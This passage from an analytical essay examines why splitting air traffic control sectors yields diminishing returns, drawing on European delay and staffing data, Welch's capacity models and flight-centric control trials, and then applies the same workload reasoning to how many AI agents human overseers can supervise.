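The table also shows that Wangnick's figure of one half varies with the size of the limit and with how much overload a centre will accept. With a 1% risk of overload, a sector with a limit of 9 can average only 46% of that limit, while a sector with a limit of 36 could average 68%.

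### Whether the unused half is waste

A group at Imperial College London had already found a similar gap at the same centre. *Framework to Assess an Area Control Centre's Operating Cost-efficiency* (Tobaruela, Schuster and colleagues, 2015) followed how Maastricht managed its staff from the start of planning to the day of operation, and found that controllers were working at only about half of their full capabilities, even though the centre was among the most advanced in Europe. Gonzalo Tobaruela's doctoral thesis, *A framework to assess the ability of automation to deliver capacity targets* (2015), examined whether automation could make up for the shortage of capacity in European airspace.

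Wangnick cites the Imperial College study when asking whether air traffic control wastes half its capacity, and answers that most of that half is a necessary safety margin. If arrivals are random, controllers need spare time on average to cope with bursts, so a figure of 50% doesn't by itself show bad management. But the safety margin can't explain all the unused time. At night, for instance, the centre keeps a team on each of its three groups even when there is too little traffic to fill them.

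The licences that prevent one team from covering two groups at night also limit the centre during the day. *A proposal for the future architecture of the European airspace* (2019), often called the Airspace Architecture Study, explains why. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's programme to modernise air traffic management, produced it for the European Commission. Controllers have to train separately for each sector they work, partly with live traffic under an instructor already qualified for that sector. To stay qualified, they must then work the sector for a minimum time, such as 30 hours every six months. Someone qualified for many sectors would struggle to meet all these minimums, so large centres divide their controllers into groups. Karlsruhe has four groups, and Madrid has two for en route traffic.

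Spare controllers in one group therefore can't relieve an overloaded team in another. The study describes a European network where some places have unused capacity while others have too much traffic. Random arrivals cause the same loss of pooling between two sectors, but here it affects whole centres and can last for hours or an entire summer.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking also describes the margin for uncertainty differently from Wangnick. Centres can't predict exactly when and at what level a flight will arrive, so they set published capacities below the highest load a team could accept. Better predictions would allow a smaller margin. Wangnick argues that flights would still bunch up even if every centre knew their exact arrival times. Better information could help a centre open a sector at the right moment, but it wouldn't spread the flights evenly unless someone also changed their timing.

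### Limited room for new sectors

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's Airspace Architecture Study agrees with Wangnick that few useful splits remain in the busiest airspace. Its section "Limited opportunity to create new sectors" concludes that splitting small and complex sectors further would add little or no capacity, because of the extra coordination and the lack of space for resolving conflicts.

The study supports this conclusion with reasoning, not with traffic figures from before and after a split. It argues for a new airspace architecture with more automation and shared data, and that change would be less urgent if centres could keep adding sectors. Wangnick's data are therefore stronger evidence, although they come from a single centre.

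The supply of radio frequencies also limits how many sectors a centre can open, and the study reports that few frequencies remain available in Europe's congested areas. A centre could have enough controllers and a sensible place for a boundary and still be unable to open the sector for lack of a frequency.

Even this study attributes only some of Europe's delays to a lack of room for new sectors. It reports that some centres had opened fewer sectors than planned because of recruitment decisions, unexpected shifts in traffic and poor deployment of staff. In 2018, staffing was the largest contributor to en route delay, which averaged 1.73 minutes per flight against a target of 0.5.

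### Sectors that centres cannot staff

When too many flights are due to enter a sector, flow managers hold some of them on the ground. The resulting delay is the main European measure of en route capacity shortfalls. According to the Performance Review Commission's *Performance Review Report* (2025), it reached 2.13 minutes per flight in 2024, the worst level since 2001. The Commission, which independently reviews air traffic management for EUROCONTROL, compared this delay with sector hours, the total time that a centre's sectors were open. The table shows the change from an earlier year to 2024 at seven of the ten centres that constrained traffic most.

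| Centre | Compared with | Traffic | Sector hours | En route delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2017 | −5% | −29% | +418% |
| Karlsruhe | 2017 | Down by less than 1% | −17% | +70% |
| Budapest | 2018 | +23% | −14% | +726% |
| Reims | 2017 | +11% | −6% | +422% |
| Athens and Makedonia | 2022 | +20% | +3% | +661% |
| Belgrade | 2019 | +29% | +7% | +1,132% |
| Marseille | 2019 | +3% | +11% | −27% |

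Marseille is the only centre in the table where sector hours grew faster than traffic, and the only one where delay fell. The Commission reports a significant inverse relationship between changes in sector hours and delay. Paris, Karlsruhe, Budapest and Reims had all opened their sectors for longer in the past, so the airspace did not prevent them from using more teams.

Karlsruhe offers the clearest comparison, because its traffic in 2024 was almost the same as in 2017. Some of its sectors had higher capacities than before and others lower. The centre had fewer staff, opened its sectors for 17% fewer hours, and caused 70% more delay. This is strong evidence that opening more sectors would have helped, although bad weather accounted for 1.3 million of the 2.9 million minutes of delay in 2024, and the war in Ukraine has changed the routes that flights take across Europe.

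Changes over a single year are less reliable evidence of what opening more sectors does. Between 2023 and 2024, Paris raised its sector hours by 10%, and its delay fell from 1.77 to 0.74 million minutes. The whole fall came from disruptions such as strikes, which caused 1.11 million minutes of delay in 2023 and 18,000 in 2024. Delay from all other causes rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.72 million minutes.

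A small shortfall in capacity can also cause a large increase in delay, because once a sector is full, every additional flight has to wait. The 422% increase in delay at Reims could therefore have come from a much smaller percentage loss of capacity.

Official statistics understate the role of staffing in delays. Centres assign a cause to each delay, and "ATC capacity" can mean either that a sector was full or that nobody was available to split it. In 2024 the Rome centre attributed none of its 805,000 minutes of delay to staffing, although EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which coordinates traffic flow across Europe, reported that staffing problems had significantly constrained the centre. In trials that ended in 2022, air traffic service providers reported that staffing had been a factor in more than 80% of the delay they had attributed to capacity or weather.

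The rules for recording delay can also hide staffing problems. If a centre restricts traffic for six hours because it lacks controllers and then for another hour because of a storm, the records can show seven hours of weather delay. Thirteen European countries have incentive schemes that ignore weather delay, so a provider may avoid a penalty by attributing its delay to weather.

More recent reports show less delay but the same shortage of staff. En route delay fell to 1.7 minutes per flight in 2025, still well above the target of 0.9, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). Aviation News' *European air traffic grew 3.3% in summer 2025 with fewer delays* (2025) reports that delay fell 31% that summer, and that the parts attributed to capacity, staffing and weather all decreased. In France, however, delay was 3.6 minutes per flight between June and August, and continuing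 capacity and staffing problems caused well over half of it, according to EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025).

The Seville centre had capacity delays from Friday to Sunday in one week of March 2026. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) for that week reports that a limited number of available sectors, linked to staffing, made the delays worse. For the week from 29 June to 5 July, EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026) attributes capacity problems in Greece to staffing and to traffic avoiding the Middle East, and those at Barcelona to rapid traffic growth and some shortage of capacity and staff.

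In 2024, the maximum number of open sectors in 29 European countries rose by 7%, but the total hours they were open rose by only 2%, while traffic grew by 5.2%, according to CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic*. CANSO represents air traffic service providers and uses the figures to argue for more investment, but they come from the EU's performance review body.

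Another sector can be worth opening even when it adds less capacity than the one before. The Performance Review Commission values a minute of en route delay at €127. If opening another sector for an hour saved 20 flights five minutes each, airlines would gain €12,700, and the sector would use 3.3 hours of controllers' duty time. The Commission argues that the savings from providing capacity where it is needed would far exceed the cost.

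None of this refutes Wangnick's claim about the densest airspace. Maastricht was not among the ten most constraining centres in 2023 or 2024, and the Brussels group reached its apparent limit with six or seven sectors open, while Karlsruhe and Paris were opening fewer sectors than they once had. Wangnick also warns that where airspace is very dense, splitting the sectors that are still combined might reduce total capacity, so opening a closed sector does not always help. To find out how often it does, centres would have to record whether another team would have added capacity. In March 2025 the Commission welcomed plans for a new delay code for cases where more controllers would have made extra capacity possible.

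## Raising capacity without another split

If handoffs, conflicts or uneven traffic limit what splitting can achieve, reducing any of them should let the same teams handle more aircraft. Some proposals would give controllers better tools, and others would redraw or abolish sector boundaries. Wangnick ended the Maastricht study by calling for higher capacity in each sector. The possible gain again depends on how a team divides its time among its tasks, so a good trial of one of these proposals would also test the explanations given so far.

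### Halving handoffs, conflicts or both

In 2008 Welch and colleagues estimated how much capacity better tools might add. They added up the modelled capacities of all the sectors in the north-eastern airspace they studied, then recalculated the total with less of each kind of work. Halving conflict work raised the total by 17%, and halving handoff work raised it by 32%. Halving both raised it by 67%, well above the 49% sum of the separate gains.

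A tool can reduce work by making a task less frequent or quicker. More accurate navigation, for instance, would leave controllers with fewer conflicts to resolve, and software that proposes a safe turn would let them resolve each one faster.

The invented sector of 20,000 cubic nautical miles shows why the joint gain is so large. With the 2008 values, its team can handle 21.9 aircraft, and spends 51% of its time on handoffs and 19% on conflicts. A tool that only halves the handoff time raises capacity to 29.8 aircraft. But the extra traffic causes more conflicts, which then take 35% of the team's time and use up much of what the tool saved. If a second tool also halves the work per conflict, each extra aircraft takes less of the team's time, and capacity rises to 36.9.

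Welch and colleagues attribute the extra gain to conflicts growing with the square of traffic, but it would occur without that growth. If a team spends 30 seconds per flight on handoffs and 30 on monitoring, and has no conflicts, halving either task cuts the total to 45 seconds and raises capacity by a third. Halving both cuts it to 30 seconds and doubles capacity, which is more than the two separate gains added together. The growth of conflicts reduces the joint gain. If all the work were resolving conflicts, halving it would raise capacity by only 41%, and the 67% lies between that and a doubling.

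These percentages come from a model that assumes 28 seconds of handoff work per flight and no recurring work, so they don't show that handoffs limit real sectors.

### Monitoring as the larger target

The 2015 version of the model, in which recurring work dominates, leads to different priorities. The table applies both sets of values to the same undivided sector.

| Work halved | Capacity, 2008 values | Capacity, 2015 values |
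|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 aircraft | 22.2 aircraft |
| Handoffs | 29.8 (+36%) | 22.9 (+3%) |
| Conflicts | 24.8 (+13%) | 23.8 (+7%) |
| Handoffs and conflicts | 36.9 (+69%) | 24.7 (+11%) |
| Recurring work | None in this version | 33.0 (+49%) |

In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch concludes that the best candidates for automation are recurring tasks, which include monitoring, giving aircraft headings and keeping aircraft properly spaced. He estimates that handoffs account for less than 10% of the work in most full sectors, and he thinks the FAA's Monitor Alert rule made the benefits of automating them look larger than they are. Monitoring aids would also be easier to introduce, because a team can use them without involving neighbouring teams. For small, crowded sectors, he recommends tools that help resolve conflicts.

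The 3% for handoffs is probably too low, because a whole handoff takes longer than 3.2 seconds. Even so, a designer would automate handoffs first under the 2008 values and last under the 2015 values.

Automating monitoring has a drawback that the model doesn't include. Controllers stay aware of the traffic by scanning it, and in most of the errors at Atlanta and Indianapolis the controller hadn't noticed the problem developing. A tool that takes over the scanning has to detect such problems reliably and alert controllers early enough for them to understand the situation and act.

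### Tube-shaped sectors

Changing a sector's shape can also reduce handoffs and conflicts. Planners have often proposed long tubes that follow the traffic between two airports. In a very long tube, flights stay with one team for so long that handoffs take almost none of the team's time. If the tube's volume is also very large, conflicts become negligible too.

That leaves only recurring work, which by itself limits a team to about 28 aircraft in level flight. *En Route Sector Capacity Model* notes that this is over 50% more than the 18 the FAA's rule normally allowed. If every aircraft were climbing or descending, the limit would be just under 20. A tool that halved recurring work would raise the limit for level flight to about 56.

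The figure of 28 is for one team, and a second team with a parallel tube could handle another 28.

A real tube might fall well short of this. One that is 600 nautical miles long, 20 miles wide and 4,000 feet high contains only about 7,900 cubic nautical miles, less than the most common American sector. Welch's formula assumes the aircraft are spread through it at random, and gives a capacity of about 20. To approach 28, the traffic would have to be so orderly that aircraft hardly ever came into conflict. This is somewhat plausible, since Welch and colleagues observed in 2008 that sectors with high peak counts tend to have more uniform traffic, and that perfectly organised traffic would cause no conflict work.

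But controllers still have to merge aircraft into the tube at suitable intervals, keep faster ones from catching up with slower ones, and get crossing traffic safely past. A tube therefore moves much of the conflict and coordination work to its ends and edges, where other teams have to do it.

### Assigning controllers to flights instead of areas

Flight-centric control goes further and removes the boundaries between teams. Each team controls particular flights anywhere in a large airspace that it shares with other teams. *25 years of Flight Centric ATC research* (Finck, Weber and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2001 proposal for "sectorless" air traffic management.

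Suppose the South and West Sectors had merged into one such airspace before EZY770N, the flight from Athens to Milan, arrived. About 20 minutes before the flight entered, an allocator would have assigned it to a team, using software that shows how many flights each team will have. The allocator, who can be a supervisor or another controller, could have changed the assignment until five minutes before entry. *Feasibility and Benefits of Implementing Flight Centric ATC* (Gil, Vidaller and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for a trial in Spain.

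The team handles EZY770N from the pilot's first call until the flight leaves the shared airspace, so there is no handoff from South to West and no change of radio frequency. Teams still have to coordinate with neighbouring sectors at the outer edge of that airspace.

With many teams in one airspace, each controller's display would be hard to read. Finck (2024), in *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, calculates that merging six sectors would put 60 to 90 aircraft on every screen. A filter therefore hides the aircraft that can't affect the controller's own flights.

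Software looks for conflicts 6 to 15 minutes ahead. If one team controls both aircraft, it resolves the conflict as usual. If two teams are involved, an algorithm considers the geometry of the conflict and the extra fuel, distance and time each aircraft would need for a solution. The controller of the less affected flight then has to resolve the conflict, while the other only watches.

Large shared areas also need new radio equipment. A VHF station covers about 200 nautical miles, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Building a seamless upper airspace to distribute traffic more effectively*. A controller whose flights are further apart than that must be able to talk through several stations.

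### What removing the boundaries could gain

Flight-centric control removes handoffs between teams but makes shared conflicts, in which different teams control the two aircraft, much more common. In ordinary sectors, conflicts are shared only if they happen near a boundary. If an allocator distributes flights evenly among k teams without regard to conflicts, the chance that one team controls both aircraft in a conflict is about 1/k. About half of all conflicts would be shared with two teams, rising to 75% with four and 90% with ten. Flight-centric control could therefore have diminishing returns of its own.

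The next table shows the estimated balance for four teams in the invented sector. In the third row, only one team spends time on a shared conflict, while in the last row each team does all the work of resolving it.

| Arrangement | Total aircraft, 2008 values | Total aircraft, 2015 values |
|---|---|---|
| Four sectors in a row along the flow | 27 | 60 |
| Four sectors, with one cut in each direction | 44 | 66 |
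| Flight-centric, one team works on each conflict | 60 | 69 |
| Flight-centric, both teams work on shared conflicts | 49 | 59 |

With the 2008 values, flight-centric control handles more aircraft than even the better sector layout in both cases. With the 2015 values, it handles 3 more than that layout in one case and 7 fewer in the other. These totals assume that each aircraft needs as much monitoring as before, but controllers also have to watch other teams' aircraft nearby. With the 2015 values, a 12% rise in recurring work would cancel the gain of 3. A large gain in a well-matched trial would therefore suggest that handoffs take much longer than 3.2 seconds.

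Better balance between teams could bring a larger gain, because an allocator can spread a local burst of traffic over all the teams. Four teams with a limit of 15 aircraft each can average about 33 aircraft in total if they work separate sectors and each may exceed its limit 1% of the time. They could average about 44 if an allocator always kept their loads equal and their total could exceed the combined limit of 60 1% of the time. A real allocator would do less well, because teams' workloads can still change after the last chance to reassign a flight.

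### Simulations in Hungary and Spain

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run much of the research. Its highest estimate, reported after a two-week study with eight controllers, is that flight-centric control could more than double controllers' efficiency. But the prototype gave the controller a separate radar display for every aircraft, which would be impractical for the 15 or more that a two-person team handles in a busy sector. The estimate was presumably relative to an average that included quiet sectors and hours, so it doesn't mean that a fully occupied team could handle twice as many aircraft.

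*Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations* (Martins, Finck and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods more directly, using the airspace above 32,500 feet over Hungary. Eleven controllers took part in eight one-hour runs in January 2019. In two runs, ten controllers worked in pairs in five sectors. In the other six, ten controllers each worked alone, as both executive and planner for their own flights. The simulated airspace held about 55 aircraft at a time in the medium runs and 73 in the busy ones.

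The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 every two minutes. In busy traffic the average was 2.26 with flight-centric control, compared with 2.71 for executives and 2.45 for planners in the sectors. In a questionnaire after each run, however, they rated flight-centric control as more work. Their scores for awareness of the traffic were also lower with flight-centric control, at 4.1 compared with 5.1 in busy traffic, although they had risen to 4.8 by the third run.

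Many of the complaints arose from conflicts between aircraft assigned to different controllers. Controllers thought that better allocation would have given both aircraft to one person in some cases. Four of them had to coordinate with more than one colleague to resolve a conflict, and the only electronic way to tell each other about a change of heading or speed was by text message. Controllers also often disliked the software's solutions. One blamed practically all of the workload on studying bad suggestions and working out better ones.

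These problems may come more from the software than from flight-centric control. The sector runs used a system that Hungarian controllers had worked with for 19 years, while the flight-centric runs used a prototype. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that the participants found it hard to separate the software from the control method. More importantly, both modes had the same number of controllers and the same traffic, so the simulation couldn't measure a gain in capacity. The traffic was also balanced across the five sectors from the start, so flight-centric control had no imbalance to correct.

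The Spanish trial, in October 2022, involved 12 controllers and 14 runs in airspace south of Madrid. Gil and colleagues tested seven situations, each once with sectors and once with flight-centric control above 36,500 feet. The situations included ordinary conflicts, the opening of an additional position and an emergency descent. In the flight-centric runs, controllers still worked in pairs, and the allocator assigned flights to each pair by their heading on entry. For example, one pair might take flights heading between 0 and 119 degrees, and another pair the rest.

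This rule was simple, but it tended to divide crossing flights between teams, because aircraft on crossing paths have different headings. Participants reported many shared conflicts, which took more time and coordination to resolve, and they thought safety suffered. They would have preferred to assign flights by expected conflicts, workload or exit point, and wanted the allocator to be able to move flights between teams later.

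Gil and colleagues also calculated how many controller hours each method would have needed for the traffic of July and August 2019. Flight-centric control would have needed fewer hours every day, even with the allocator counted as an extra person. But this was a staffing calculation, and workload in the simulation did not fall significantly. They conclude that the method is feasible in the Spanish upper airspace but "has not been fully accepted" in the form they tested.

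Other results are also mixed. In the first round of SESAR simulations, controllers were more productive but aircraft burned more fuel below 24,500 feet, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In a later simulation of Hungarian airspace, 15 controllers from six air navigation providers handled the shared area and the airspace around it, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. Finck, Klünker and Paz Goncalves Martins (2023) argue in *Validation of the Flight Centric ATC Concept using Hungarian Airspace* that flight-centric control lets fewer controllers handle the same traffic. That would help centres short of staff, but it doesn't show that adding more teams would raise capacity further than splitting does.

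### Where flight-centric control stands

Flight-centric control was still at the research stage in 2025. Finck, Weber and colleagues expected it to reach technology readiness level 6 for low- and medium-complexity airspace within one country. At that level, developers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions but not yet put it into live operation. CORDIS's *Flight Centric ATC Project* describes two further exercises, one in November 2024 and one planned for March and April 2025. Their aims include better allocation rules and procedures for conflicts.

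That goal does not include the busiest airspace, where splitting has come closest to its limit. Gil and colleagues recommend raising the floor of the shared area to avoid dense traffic and aircraft that are climbing or descending. So far, flight-centric control looks better suited to places where teams have too little traffic than to those like Maastricht's Brussels group.

A centre could pool more staff across a larger shared area. Finck, Weber and Korn (2025), in *Flight Centric ATC*, calculate how many fewer controllers a single European area would have needed on 5 July 2019, one of the busiest days in European aviation. They assign flights to controllers by workload and compare the number of controllers needed with the number that sectors required that day. This shows the value of balancing traffic across a continent, but not whether controllers could cope with the shared conflicts.

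Flight-centric control also requires a person or a program to balance the work by deciding who controls each flight. In sectors, the aircraft's position determines this. *Flight Centric ATC* (Weber, Paz Goncalves Martins and colleagues, 2025) examines how the flight-centric method would change the supervisor's job.

### More traffic for each controller

DLR is also working on a less drastic way to pool staff. Its *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes licences based on general skills, which would let controllers work in more sectors than they can now. Spare controllers could then relieve overloaded colleagues in another group without moving any boundaries. Handoffs and conflicts would also stay the same, so this would help with uneven staffing but wouldn't raise the capacity of a sector that is already full.

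Finck argues that flight-centric control can handle either more traffic with the same number of controllers or the same traffic with fewer, but can't yet do both. To achieve both, he proposes pairing each controller with a machine. Better tools would first support the usual team of two, then a single controller. In the last stage, a "digital controller" would handle level flights with no conflicts, while the human handled the complicated ones. The machine's decisions would still appear on the human's screen.

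In 2026, DLR reported that European controllers testing such a partner, the Digital Interactive Radar Controller, safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity. Since the tool is meant to let one person do the work of two, this could mean 2.5 times as much traffic per controller. If the result holds up, the gain is far larger than a third or fourth split usually brings, and it fits Welch's view that monitoring takes up most of a team's time.

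But DLR's announcement includes no workload measurements and no comparison with controllers working without the tool. Centres also declare a capacity below the most that a team can handle, so some of the extra 25% may have been available already. The planner whom the machine would replace also checks the other controller's work, so a controller working with a machine would have to get that check from the machine or do without it.

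## Which costs carry over to human overseers of AI agents

Overseeing several AI agents is partly like controlling air traffic. The agents work at the same time, each needs attention every so often, and one can interfere with another's work. When there are too many agents for one overseer, an organisation can add a second and divide the agents between them, much as a centre divides a sector. How much capacity the second overseer adds depends on which costs of splitting a sector also arise when dividing agents.

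### What overseers do

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and stops to ask which time zone defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout and stops to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person who assigned both tasks now has to answer both questions. They may also have to approve individual actions, such as deleting a file, and still have to check the finished work.

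Most people oversee very few agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many agents users of OpenAI's agent tool, Codex, ran at once during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% stayed at one, and 28.6% reached five or more at some point. The median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

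Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Some of that waiting presumably happened while people slept or sat in meetings, so the figure doesn't show that people were overloaded all day.

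Software is taking over much of the work of approving agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace approval requests by default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding tool. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Overseers now have fewer small interruptions, but they still handle the questions and checks that take more thought.

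### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time a person then needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up a fraction IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse:

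FO = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose the agent building the sales report works for 24 minutes on its own and then needs one minute of attention. It uses 4% of the overseer's time, so the fan-out is 25. If the overseer should be busy no more than 80% of the time, as in Welch's model of controllers, the limit is 20 agents.

The formula is like Welch's equation with only recurring work in it, and it applies to a single overseer. If recurring work were all that took up overseers' time, two could manage exactly twice as many agents as one.

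Olsen and Goodrich point out several weaknesses themselves. Interaction effort isn't constant, because an operator with more robots takes longer to decide which one to help next and has to recall or rediscover each robot's situation. They suspect that recalling or rediscovering the situation limits fan-out the most. If it raised the interaction time in the example from one minute to two, the fan-out would fall from 25 to 13. Neglect time also depends on trust, since people who doubt a robot intervene sooner. A designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, which may achieve nothing useful.

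Most of the effort is mental, so it is hard to time. Olsen and Goodrich estimate it indirectly, for instance from neglect time and an observed fan-out, but an estimate based on fan-out can't then be used to predict fan-out independently. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a similar method, replacing neglect time with the time a robot stays active. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and false alarms don't matter.

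Developers report figures much lower than 20 for AI agents. OpenAI reported that most of its engineers could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at once. With more, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity dropped. These observations are the company's impression of its own staff, not experimental results. A fan-out of five corresponds to two minutes of attention for every eight minutes of independent work.

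Another way to measure fan-out is to give a person more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. By that measure, someone with five open sessions, each waiting 80% of the time, has a fan-out of one. That is probably too low, because the 80% at Anthropic includes time when nobody was trying to keep the agents busy, but the number of open sessions clearly overstates how many agents a person keeps working.

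### Checks and handovers

Controllers' recurring work carries over most obviously to overseers, who keep checking whether agents have stalled or misunderstood the task. Adding overseers divides this work cleanly.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that nobody can review every decision made by a fleet of agents that runs continuously, so overseers have to choose which agents to examine and rely on the others to escalate problems. This saves time only if the agents can tell which problems are urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) compared the agents to children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Some employees have built more agents to sort the requests.

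Overseers hand over agents much less often than controllers hand off aircraft, because an agent can stay with the same person until its task is finished. The exceptions are agents that run for longer than a working day. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions. If these agents need supervision at all hours, one shift has to hand them over to the next, and the incoming overseer has to learn what each agent has done and what it is waiting for.

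Suppose the shift handover takes 10 minutes per agent in every eight-hour shift. Each agent then requires 6% of an overseer's time instead of 4%, and the number of agents per overseer falls from 20 to 13. A second overseer on the same shift still adds another 13, because the number of handovers per agent depends on how many shifts there are in a day, not on how many overseers work each shift. By contrast, each time an airspace sector is split across the flow of traffic, every flight needs an additional handoff.

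An organisation can still recreate the problem by dividing oversight into stages. If one person approves an agent's plan, another its spending and a third its security, each has to understand the task before deciding. The agent then passes from one overseer to the next, as an aircraft passes from sector to sector, and adding another stage doesn't let the other overseers handle more agents.

### Agents whose work collides

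Agents can conflict, as aircraft can, wherever they share something. Suppose the checkout agent writes code that uses an existing function for calculating discounts, while an agent under another overseer changes how that function works. Each agent's work passes its own tests, but the checkout charges the wrong price once someone combines the two. Agents can also conflict when one deletes records that another is still counting, or when two each plan to spend what remains of the same budget.

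If one person oversees both agents, that person can resolve the collision alone. If the agents have different overseers, both overseers have to understand the problem and agree on which agent should change its work, much as two sector teams do when a conflict crosses their boundary. A fleet resembles flight-centric control in that each overseer is responsible for particular agents, which may work anywhere in the shared code. With many overseers, most collisions will be between agents with different overseers unless someone groups the agents carefully.

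The usual advice to developers is to avoid such dependencies. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that agents can work in parallel only if their tasks are independent, since dependent tasks have to wait for each other however many agents are available. Current tools don't always keep the agents' work separate. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes how a main agent in Codex can start subagents that each keep their own conversation but work on the same files. One subagent can therefore change a file while another is relying on its old contents.

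Agents can do some of the coordinating themselves, but this uses computing. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that in the first week of November, 57% of the firm's spending on Claude, measured in weighted units of text, went on turns started by another agent's message, and about 20% on turns started by people. The firm has since introduced a lock, so that agents claim shared machine capacity directly instead of asking each other for it. This is one small firm's account of one week, and it measures computing, not human attention. But it shows that coordination can take up a large share of a fleet's work even when overseers take no part in it.

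### Uneven demand

Agents' questions arrive as irregularly as aircraft. In the simple queue described earlier, if an overseer is busy 80% of the time, questions wait on average four times as long as they take to answer. If two such overseers shared one queue, the average wait would fall to about 1.8 times the answering time, because one could answer a question while the other was busy. Dividing the agents between them loses this benefit, just as splitting a sector does.

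In a shared queue, though, an overseer who doesn't know the agent has to learn the context before answering. If that made answering take slightly more than 10% longer, the average wait would be as long as with two separate queues.

Wang and colleagues study how software could manage the demand on one person. In their model, the person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent with a question can work on other parts of its task, or search old records for an answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. Each answer delays the other agents, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much every pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. A policy based on these pairwise delays reduced the total penalty, which includes delays, searches and interruptions, by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules.

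They also tested the policy with AI agents that had to choose suppliers, four tasks at a time. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the agents asked an average of 3 questions instead of 4, and costs were 11% lower than with a policy that treated each task separately. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available, the policy saved almost nothing.

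Adding overseers reduces this kind of pairwise delay, since fewer agents compete for each person. But each added overseer also increases the share of collisions between agents that two people have to settle.

Long quiet periods are a problem too. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the same person can, on the same day, suffer from too much checking and lose vigilance from having too little to do. An overseer whose average workload is well under 80% may therefore still miss a problem.

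### From one overseer to sixteen

An invented example shows how checks and collisions combine. Each of k overseers supervises n agents and spends 4% of their time on each. They also spend 0.05% of their time on every pairing of one of their own agents with another overseer's agent, to make sure the two don't interfere. In an eight-hour day, that is 19 minutes per agent and 14 seconds per pairing. An overseer has n agents and the others have (k − 1)n between them, so the overseers are fully occupied when

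0.04n + 0.0005(k − 1)n² = 0.8

The last column of the table shows the results if each agent can interfere with only five others, spread at random across the fleet, and each pairing still adds the same amount of work.

| Overseers | Agents each | Total agents | Gain per added overseer | Total if each agent affects only five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 33 | 13.1 | 39 |
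| 4 | 13.3 | 53 | 10.1 | 76 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 84 | 7.6 | 152 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 128 | 5.6 | 302 |

With sixteen overseers, each has 8 agents and 960 pairings to consider. The pairings take up 48% of each overseer's time, and their own agents take up 32%. Doubling the number of overseers from eight to sixteen multiplies the total number of agents they can oversee by 1.53. With further doublings, the factor approaches 1.41, as in the square-root law for sectors, because pairings, like conflicts, grow with the square of the total.

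If each agent affects only five others, the manageable fleet grows almost in proportion to the number of overseers. Even if each of those pairings took 1% of an overseer's time, twenty times as much as before, eight overseers could manage about 76 agents and sixteen could manage about 147. The return from adding overseers therefore depends less on how much time a collision takes than on whether the number of possible collisions per agent grows with the fleet.

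They also depend on how much attention each agent needs on its own. If each agent took 20% of an overseer's time, in line with OpenAI's three to five sessions, one overseer could manage 4 agents and sixteen could manage about 57, close to the 64 that linear growth would give. Collisions would hardly matter because overseers couldn't run enough agents to make them common. If agents became more independent and each took only 4% of an overseer's time, each overseer could manage more of them, but returns would diminish more sharply as overseers were added.

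In the example, the total number of agents keeps rising without limit, in line with the square root of the number of overseers. It would fall only if each overseer lost more time as the number of colleagues grew. If overseers didn't have to check pairings but each spent 1% of their time keeping up with each colleague, 40 overseers could manage 410 agents but 60 could manage only 315. Organisations usually avoid this by not having everyone confer with everyone else.

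### Why agents may be easier to divide than aircraft

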